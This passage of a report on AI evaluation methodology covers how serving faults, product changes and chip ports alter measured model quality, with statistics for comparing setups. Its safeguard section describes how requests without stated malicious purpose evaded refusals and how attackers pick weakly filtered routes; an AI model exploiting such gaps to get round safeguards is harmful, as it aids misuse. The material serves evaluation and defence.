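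Users did notice the faults, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not sent as feedback. The engineers therefore often couldn't look at the examples they needed. The complaints also seemed to contradict each other, because each fault had different symptoms and a different rate on each platform. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

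The first fault affected so few requests that it would have been hard to detect with any benchmark. Suppose a model normally gets 90 percent of a test's questions right, and every misrouted request fails. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the score drops to about 89.3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, an evaluator would need about 28,000 questions before the fault and another 28,000 after it began. With 16 percent misrouted, about 100 questions each time would be enough, but only if the second test happened to run around the worst hour. These figures are optimistic, since many misrouted requests probably still got a usable answer.

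Anthropic has since written evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where routing errors can show up. Continuous testing addresses the timing problem, since a test run before 5 August could not have found any of the faults. It helps less with rare faults, which a small daily test could miss for weeks.

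The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, thought the most interesting thing about the postmortem was the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. He objected that Anthropic's answer was just to rely more on evaluations. His criticism is fair for the top-k fault, because engineers could compare the approximate ranking with an exact one without prompting the model, much as emulator developers compare an instruction's results with those of a real chip. They would have to try many batch sizes and surrounding operations to trigger the bug. But only a test of the whole service could reveal the misrouting.

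### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The 2025 faults were beneath the model or in the routing to it. In spring 2026, customers again complained that Claude had become worse, but this time the API was working normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the layers around the model. These changes affected Claude Code and two related products.

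The first was a deliberate change to Claude Code's effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the choice more visible. On 7 April, the company restored the higher default.

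The second was a bug in a change Anthropic made on 26 March to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break. The program was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the session resumed, but it deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools. The same kind of loss lowered the scores of MiniMax's M2 by up to 23 points in its developer's tests.

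The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, at most 100 in the final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider set of evaluations. On one of them, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3 percent lower with the instruction. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

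Anyone who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code therefore went through five configurations in less than seven weeks, counting only these three changes.

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Reasoning deleted at every turn after a long break | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March to 7 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7 to 10 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10 to 16 April | High | No | No |
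| 16 to 20 April | High | No | Yes |

An evaluator who called Opus 4.6 through the API during these weeks would have got accurate results for other API customers but overestimated its performance for many Claude Code users. Running the test in Claude Code would have revealed the lower effort if the evaluator had left the effort setting unchanged. It probably would not have revealed the deleted reasoning, because automated tests rarely pause for an hour mid-task.

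#### Why Anthropic's staff did not see it

Many Anthropic employees use Claude Code every day, but a good number of them had a version for testing new features, which differed from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. One, on how the program queues messages, ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displays the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public versions. The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and finding the cause took more than a week.

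InfoQ (2026) writes that neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use caught any of the three problems. That is slightly too harsh about the first, since Anthropic had measured the loss from lower effort and judged it acceptable. But even though Anthropic developed both the model and the product and had full access to each, its staff spent several weeks using something different from what customers had. Outside evaluators are unlikely to avoid this mismatch just by choosing the right product.

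Some of the best evidence came from a user's records of actual work. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from investigating problems first towards editing immediately, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, and the tasks in such records can change as well as the product. However, the symptoms she described are close to those Anthropic later explained.

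Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code. It has also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

### Open-weight models have no single home

One company is at least responsible for every version of Claude, whereas anyone with enough hardware can serve an open-weight model. Even the developer of an open-weight model may serve it on several kinds of chip.

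In a recent case, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek says Ascend 950 hardware already handles substantial customer traffic. The same code supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. Outside evaluators may well continue to use Nvidia chips, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2.

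No one seems to have published a comparison of V4.1 Flash's answers on the two kinds of chip. DeepSeek's figures for the Ascend servers measure speed, such as a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token. Evaluators therefore have to judge from results on other models and older chips.

#### What happens to average scores

The closest comparison is in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which tests an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, on 16 benchmarks, both on Huawei's Ascend 910 and through DeepSeek's official API. The Huawei version scored lower on eleven and higher on five. Its largest loss was 0.73 points, on a test of factual questions in Chinese, and its largest gain was 2.13 points, on a Chinese exam. On average, it scored about 0.1 points higher.

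This is good evidence that a careful port can preserve a model's average ability. But Huawei helped build the system under test, and none of the 16 benchmarks measures safety. The two versions also used different number formats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chip. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) explains that the Ascend 910C can't calculate directly in the 8-bit floating-point format DeepSeek used to train R1, so engineers converted the model to 8-bit integers. For the newer V4 Pro, the Ascend guide in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* uses a version labeled w4a8, for 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate values. Two companies can therefore serve models that have the same name but different weight values.

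Conversion doesn't always go so well. *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested three ways of reducing the precision of reasoning models on Ascend chips, and the scores were consistently lower than published ones from graphics processors. The published scores came from a different study, so other differences in setup may explain some of the gap.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is a much larger comparison and covers three other makes of chip. It used the vLLM engine to run open-weight models on Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi3. The models answered questions about sets of documents, including questions about things the documents never mention. For seven models, accuracy differed by 0.24 to 0.94 points between the Nvidia and AMD chips. The rate of invented answers differed by up to 2.58 points, but the rate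 for the model with that gap also differed by 2.38 points between two servers with the same Nvidia chips.

Changing the processor, like changing the server load, can change a model's text while leaving its average score almost the same. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the same small model received identical requests on two Nvidia processors of the same generation. Its output differed for about 58 percent of the requests in the main experiments, even though the engine was batch-invariant. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, and all nine rechecked conclusions stayed the same.

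#### When the software version matters more than the chip

One exception in Roig's study is more relevant to the fifth premise than the rule. With documents of up to 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1 running on AMD chips invented answers to 14.38 percent of the trick questions at each of three temperatures. On Nvidia chips, the rate was between 6.35 and 8.43 percent. An evaluator who saw only the AMD results would have trusted the model much less than one who saw only the Nvidia results.

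Roig suspects that the difference came from the software version rather than the chip. The Nvidia servers ran a version of vLLM about two months newer than the one on the AMD servers. In earlier informal tests, the same model had sometimes done worse on the Nvidia chips, and that gap disappeared once both sides used the same version. The study did not repeat the 32,000-token test with matching versions, so this explanation is likely but unproved. If it is right, two months of software updates made more difference than switching chip manufacturers did for any of the seven models in the main comparison.

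Software for newer kinds of chip probably changes results more often, because it still has more faults to repair. vLLM Ascend's *Release note* lists a repair for inaccurate results from DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models on long texts. Tests of those models on long documents before the repair may have measured the fault as well as the model. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared basic operations across five makers' platforms and found 13 operations on Huawei's platform that returned wrong values or data of the wrong type or shape.

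*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes how such faults affect someone running an evaluation. Yu ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 chips to score twenty other models' answers to questions about values and safety. A second project added image input to the same model. The software needed twelve patches to work. Yu also had to switch off several features that made the system faster, some because they gave wrong results or crashed.

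The most worrying faults produced no error message. When Yu divided the image model between two groups of chips, the software merged several streams of numbers that should have stayed separate, and the output was wrong. The server could also start normally and then fail on the first real request, because its start-up checks used different code.

After the repairs, the image model matched or exceeded its reference scores on two benchmarks. Yu reports no such scores for the safety judge, so the evidence that it worked correctly is weaker. A fault in the stack that runs a judge can distort the safety scores of every model the judge grades, even if each model ran on its own deployed stack. The study covers one type of machine and one line of engine versions. Huawei's newer chips and DeepSeek's own code may well have fewer problems.

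### What a test on the deployed stack certifies

Suppose three evaluators had tested Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's own API in August 2025. The first, on 1 August, would have encountered none of the three faults. The second, on 20 August, would have had perhaps one request in 125 sent to the wrong server. The third, on 30 August, would have encountered more misrouting, corrupted tokens on some TPUs and possibly the ranking bug. All three would have been testing the deployed stack under the same model name, but each result would describe the servers that the evaluator's requests happened to reach that day.

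The fifth premise therefore fails as a general assumption, but tests on the deployed stack are still the most direct evidence of what users get. A test through the API could not have found the three problems in Claude Code, and a test through Vertex AI would almost certainly have missed the three faults of 2025. Evaluators need to record the date, the service and as much of the configuration as they can learn, and someone has to repeat the tests after changes.

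Developers are in the best position to evaluate the stack as it changes, since they know when they change it and can test continuously. Outsiders often learn about a change only if the company announces it. DeepSeek's release of its production code helps, because an evaluator with Ascend 950 hardware could rebuild one exact version of the serving software and run it again months later. Even then, the evaluator would need to know whether DeepSeek was still using that version.

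How quickly a result goes out of date also depends on whether it shows a capability or a refusal. If a model wrote a working attack on a browser in one test, its weights are capable of that, and a later bug in the routing doesn't change it. But a service's refusals of every request for such an attack may have depended on a system prompt or filter that the company can replace the next day.

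## Choosing where to run an evaluation, and checking that two setups agree

Testing whether a model can write an attack requires a different setup from testing whether a service will refuse to write one. An evaluator should therefore decide what a test is for before choosing where to run it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same advice to outside evaluators. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain.

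### The most a model can do

To test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, the evaluator should use whatever setup brings out the model's best performance, even if no customer has it. An attacker may build a better scaffold than the developer's, and anyone who downloads open weights can leave out the developer's filters.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models whose system-level safeguards were off, but it did not test any version without trained-in refusals. Its figures may therefore understate maximal capability on tasks that a model refused.

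Faults in the setup mostly lower such a result. A missing marker in the prompt, a lost tool call or a container that runs out of memory can turn a success into a failure, but they are unlikely to produce a working attack. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5 percent of attempts on a sound setup. The chance of seeing no success in 50 attempts is then about 8 percent. If a faulty wrapper spoils 60 percent of the attempts, the success rate falls to 2 percent and the chance of seeing no success rises to about 36 percent. The same kind of fault that makes a model look worse than it is on an ordinary benchmark makes it look safer than it is on a test of dangerous capabilities.

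Some faults raise scores instead, such as an internet connection that lets an agent find the answer online. Evaluators can catch many of these by reading the transcripts of successful attempts, since there may be only a few. Faults that lower scores are harder to catch because the attempts they spoil are mixed in with hundreds of genuine failures.

Best-case testing has no natural end. Another week of work on the scaffold might raise the score again, so the result is only a lower limit on what the model can do. Tuning can also inflate a score if the evaluator adjusts the prompt on the same questions used for the final score. To prevent this, the International Network suggests setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

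GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so that leaves 40 to 60 for the final score. For a model that gets about 75 percent right, 50 questions give a margin of error of 12 percentage points either way. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a benchmark this small is hardly large enough for both heavy tuning and a precise score.

### How a product behaves for its users

A company thinking of buying a coding agent needs results from the deployed stack, with the settings its own staff would have. Tests with a better scaffold or a longer time limit would measure a product the company can't buy.

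The company also needs to know more than the average success rate. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, points out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If an agent fails on the same tasks every time, its users can learn which tasks not to give it, but they can't do this if it fails on different tasks in each run. The Princeton researchers therefore run every task five times.

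Bjarnason and colleagues recommend two measures that separate these cases. The measure pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. If an agent has a 70 percent chance on every task and its attempts are independent, then

pass@5 = 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8 percent

pass^5 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 16.8 percent

An agent that always solves the same 70 percent of tasks scores 70 percent on both pass^5 and pass@5. Pass^5 is the better measure for a customer who needs the job done properly every time, and pass@5 is better for someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

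The main objection to testing the deployed stack is that it may change soon afterwards. Before a release, no stack is serving the model to the public yet. The developer can test the model on the servers and in the product version it plans to use at launch, then repeat part of the test after the launch. OpenAI found the mismatch behind its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 through a comparison of this kind.

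Outside evaluators cannot test an unreleased closed model without the developer's help. In the United States, NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists arranging voluntary agreements with developers among the tasks of the center, which used to be CAISI.

### Which of two models is better

An evaluator can compare two models in one common setup or give each the setup that suits it best. According to the International Network, the scoring should always be the same for both models, but the prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

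When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used the same agent scaffold and token budgets for every model and committed to a set of benchmarks in advance. On those benchmarks, CAISI found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was near Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the disagreement, since V4 Pro did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including private ones.

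A common scaffold can favour one model, and "equal budgets" can mean different things. CAISI sets budgets in tokens, while Z.ai used time for one set of 869 tasks in its model card for *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai gave agents 2 or 6 hours and adjusted the model's share of that time to each model's published speed (115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3, 47 for Qwen3.8 Max and 40 for Kimi K3). At those speeds, GLM-5.3 could generate 828,000 tokens in two hours without interruption, and Kimi K3 could generate 288,000.

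That comparison is reasonable for a customer with a deadline, but it favors the model with the fastest servers, which in this case was Z.ai's own. Equal token budgets, or limits high enough that they rarely matter, are better for comparing the models' capabilities.

Running both comparisons is safest, if the budget allows. If the same model wins in the common setup and when each model has its best setup, the conclusion doesn't depend on a choice of setup that readers might dispute. If the order changes, the evaluator should publish both results, as ARC Prize now does.

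### Whether safeguards hold

If a company's service adds filters to a model, a test of the safeguards has to include those filters, so testing the model alone on the evaluator's own servers is not enough.

The evaluator also has to choose tasks that resemble real misuse. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which state no malicious purpose. CAISI used only prompts to try to get past the safeguards in these tests, so it treats the results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model.

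Attackers can also choose the stack. If a company sells the same model through a well-protected chat product and a lightly filtered API, a good result for the chat product is weak evidence that attackers can't misuse the model. The evaluator should test every route an attacker could use, or at least the one that seems weakest.

Faults in the wrapper can also make a model look safer than it is. If the wrapper loses a harmful tool call, an automatic grader may count the attempt as a refusal. Evaluators therefore need to check that the model declined, rather than tried and failed. Even if a service blocks all 300 requests in a random sample, the true share that gets through could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which matters because an attacker can send thousands of requests.

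### What official guidance asks for

The most formal requirements come from the EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). Developers can choose to sign it as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was due to start a year later. The Code's safety chapter covers only developers whose models pose systemic risks. The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but one of its principles is that developers should assess risks in context.

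Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the elicitation requirements in Appendix 3 of that chapter. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match what potential misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. Examples include adjusting computing time, rate limits, scaffolds and tools. The International Network notes that the appendix also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

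No single setup is likely to meet all these demands. A skilled attacker's scaffold may be very different from the normal product, and a product that changes every week is hard to reproduce. A developer would probably need both a best-case test and a test of the product, each with a full record of its configuration.

American guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft known as NIST AI 800-2, written mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. The Princeton University comment quotes the draft's warning that the statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the task environment. This matters when comparing stacks because the margin of error next to a score usually covers random variation in the questions and sampled tokens, but not the difference that another engine or scaffold would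 have made.

The International Network's guide deals more directly with serving. It warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and asks evaluators to record the provider and whatever they know about its configuration. To detect a degraded model, it recommends checking that results on the exploratory questions are broadly consistent with published scores. But the guide suggests only two to five such questions, which can reveal a server that returns gibberish but are too few to detect a 10-point drop in the model's score.

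The guide also leaves out tests of safeguards and refers readers elsewhere for most of the detail on agents, although the stack matters a great deal for both. NIST is preparing more guidance, on measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system helps people carry out a task, and is taking comments on a draft until February 2027.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two setups both score about 75 percent. An evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If each setup gets its own random sample of questions, the number needed for each is

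*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the accuracy, 0.75, and *d* is the difference, 0.03. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. The answer is about 3,270 questions per setup.

The evaluator can manage with far fewer by giving both setups the same questions and comparing the answers pair by pair. Some questions are much harder than others, and pairing removes most of the noise this causes. Only the questions that one setup gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If *q* is the share of such questions,

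*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*q* − *d*²) / *d*²

If the setups differ on 10 percent of questions (*q* = 10 percent), the evaluator needs about 860 questions. One setup alone would then be right on 6.5 percent of questions, and the other alone on 3.5 percent. The evaluator would need about 430 questions if *q* were 5 percent and about 1,740 if it were 20 percent.

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. With a single run on each setup, an evaluator could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points if the answers are paired and *q* is 10 percent, or about 12 points with separate samples of that size. CAISI used this benchmark to check its own servers, and its score of 91.4 percent for GLM-5.2 has a standard error of 2.0 points. Matching Z.ai's published score was enough to rule out a badly broken server, but CAISI could easily have missed a loss of 3 points.

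Running the same questions several times also helps. Epoch AI notes that evaluators usually run benchmarks like GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results. If the disagreements on 10 percent of questions were due only to chance, 16 runs on each setup would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 6 points to about 1.6.

Repeating a benchmark doesn't add new questions, however. In AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Sixteen runs can show that two setups agree on these 198 questions, but they are weaker evidence that the setups would agree on different questions.

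### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose an evaluator runs GPQA-Diamond once on each setup and finds no significant difference. If the setups differ on 10 percent of questions, this test would miss a true gap of 3 points about 73 percent of the time. A shorter test would miss it even more often, so treating "no significant difference" as proof of equivalence would make equivalence easier to show with a weaker test.

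An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round:

1. Before running anything, choose a margin, which is the largest difference that would be acceptable.
2. Run the same questions on both setups, with the same scoring.
3. Count the questions that only the first setup got right, *b*, and those that only the second got right, *c*.
4. Calculate the difference, (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error, √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.
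5. Go 1.645 standard errors either way from the difference to get a 90 percent confidence interval. The setups are equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin.

The table applies this to two invented tests with the same 1-point difference and a margin of 3 points.

| | 1,000 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first setup was right | 55 | 11 |
| Only the second setup was right | 45 | 9 |
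| Difference | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 90 percent interval | −0.6 to 2.6 points | −2.7 to 4.7 points |
| Equivalent within 3 points? | Yes | Not shown |

Neither test finds a significant difference, but only the longer one shows that the setups agree closely enough. With the same margin and 10 percent disagreement, an evaluator needs about 950 questions for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence if the setups are equally good. If one is actually 1 point better, the evaluator needs about 1,540.

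The margin should depend on the decision. A 3-point margin may be fine for choosing a chatbot but too wide for ranking two models with similar scores. The noise of the reference setup puts a practical limit on how small the margin can be, since a second setup can't be expected to match the first more closely than repeated runs of the first match each other. Moonshot used that noise to set its threshold for companies serving Kimi K2. But a noisy reference is not a good reason to accept a large loss, because the evaluator can reduce the noise with more runs.

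Two setups can have similar average scores but give different answers, so it makes sense to also compare refusals, error messages and answer lengths. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, the DeepSeek model's answers to GPQA questions were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama than on the reference setup. A difference that large would strongly suggest a fault even if the scores had matched.

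These checks are easiest when the evaluator controls both setups. Some methods can detect whether an outside provider has reduced a model's precision, but according to Epoch AI, they need a correct local copy of the model, knowledge of the provider's engine, and access to settings such as the random seed. Not all providers offer that access. Outsiders have no local copy of a closed model, so they can usually only compare the services that sell it with one another.

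### The noise between two runs of an agent

Agent evaluations need more repeated runs than question-and-answer tests because small differences between runs have more time to grow. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then used different strategies. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation of scores between runs was more than 1.5 points.

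If the standard deviation of a single run is 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two identical setups would then differ by more than 4 points about one time in seventeen. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that published improvements of 2 to 3 points may be just noise.

An evaluator would need four full runs on each setup to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between them. A 1-point difference would take 36 runs on each, or 18,000 attempts per setup on a 500-task benchmark. These are minimums because they assume noise of 1.5 points, and the measured noise was higher. Most outside evaluators couldn't afford the larger test, so they should usually avoid claims about 1-point differences between agents.

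### What a report should state about its stack

Readers need to know which stack produced a score to judge whether it applies to the stack they use. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. The International Network adds the provider, the version of the evaluation code and the prompt templates, and tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model and of any model that grades it.

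Given the faults that evaluators have run into, a report should include at least:

- the model version, the number format of the weights, and the dates of the runs
- the provider or, for a self-hosted model, the chips and the engine with its version
- the system prompt, chat template, sampling settings, reasoning effort and length limits
- the scaffold and its version, the tools, and whether the model's reasoning carries over between turns
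- the sandbox's memory, time limits and network access
- which safeguards were on, both in the model and around it
- how the scoring treated refused requests, timeouts and crashes
- the number of questions and runs, with a confidence interval
- any comparison with a reference setup, including the margin and the result
- signs that the model recognised the test.

The *GLM-5.3* model card already does some of this. For ExploitBench, it gives the exact version of Claude Code, the reasoning effort, the sampling settings and the limit of 128,000 new tokens, and it states that the model had no web tools.

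Reports should also give results for each question where possible. ISED uses the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent. A rival that scores 87 may not be better, because the intervals overlap. This warning is sensible, but overlapping intervals don't prove that two scores are equal. Suppose two setups answer the same 1,000 questions and score 83 and 85 percent. Their separate intervals overlap, but if only the higher-scoring setup was right on 30 questions and only the lower-scoring one on 10, the paired interval for the difference is 0.8 to 3.2 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance. Readers can't calculate that paired interval from the two averages alone.

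Some details are worth keeping private, because published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and a list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. ISED suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. Most facts about the stack can go in the public version, because an engine's version number or a container's memory limit helps an attacker very little.
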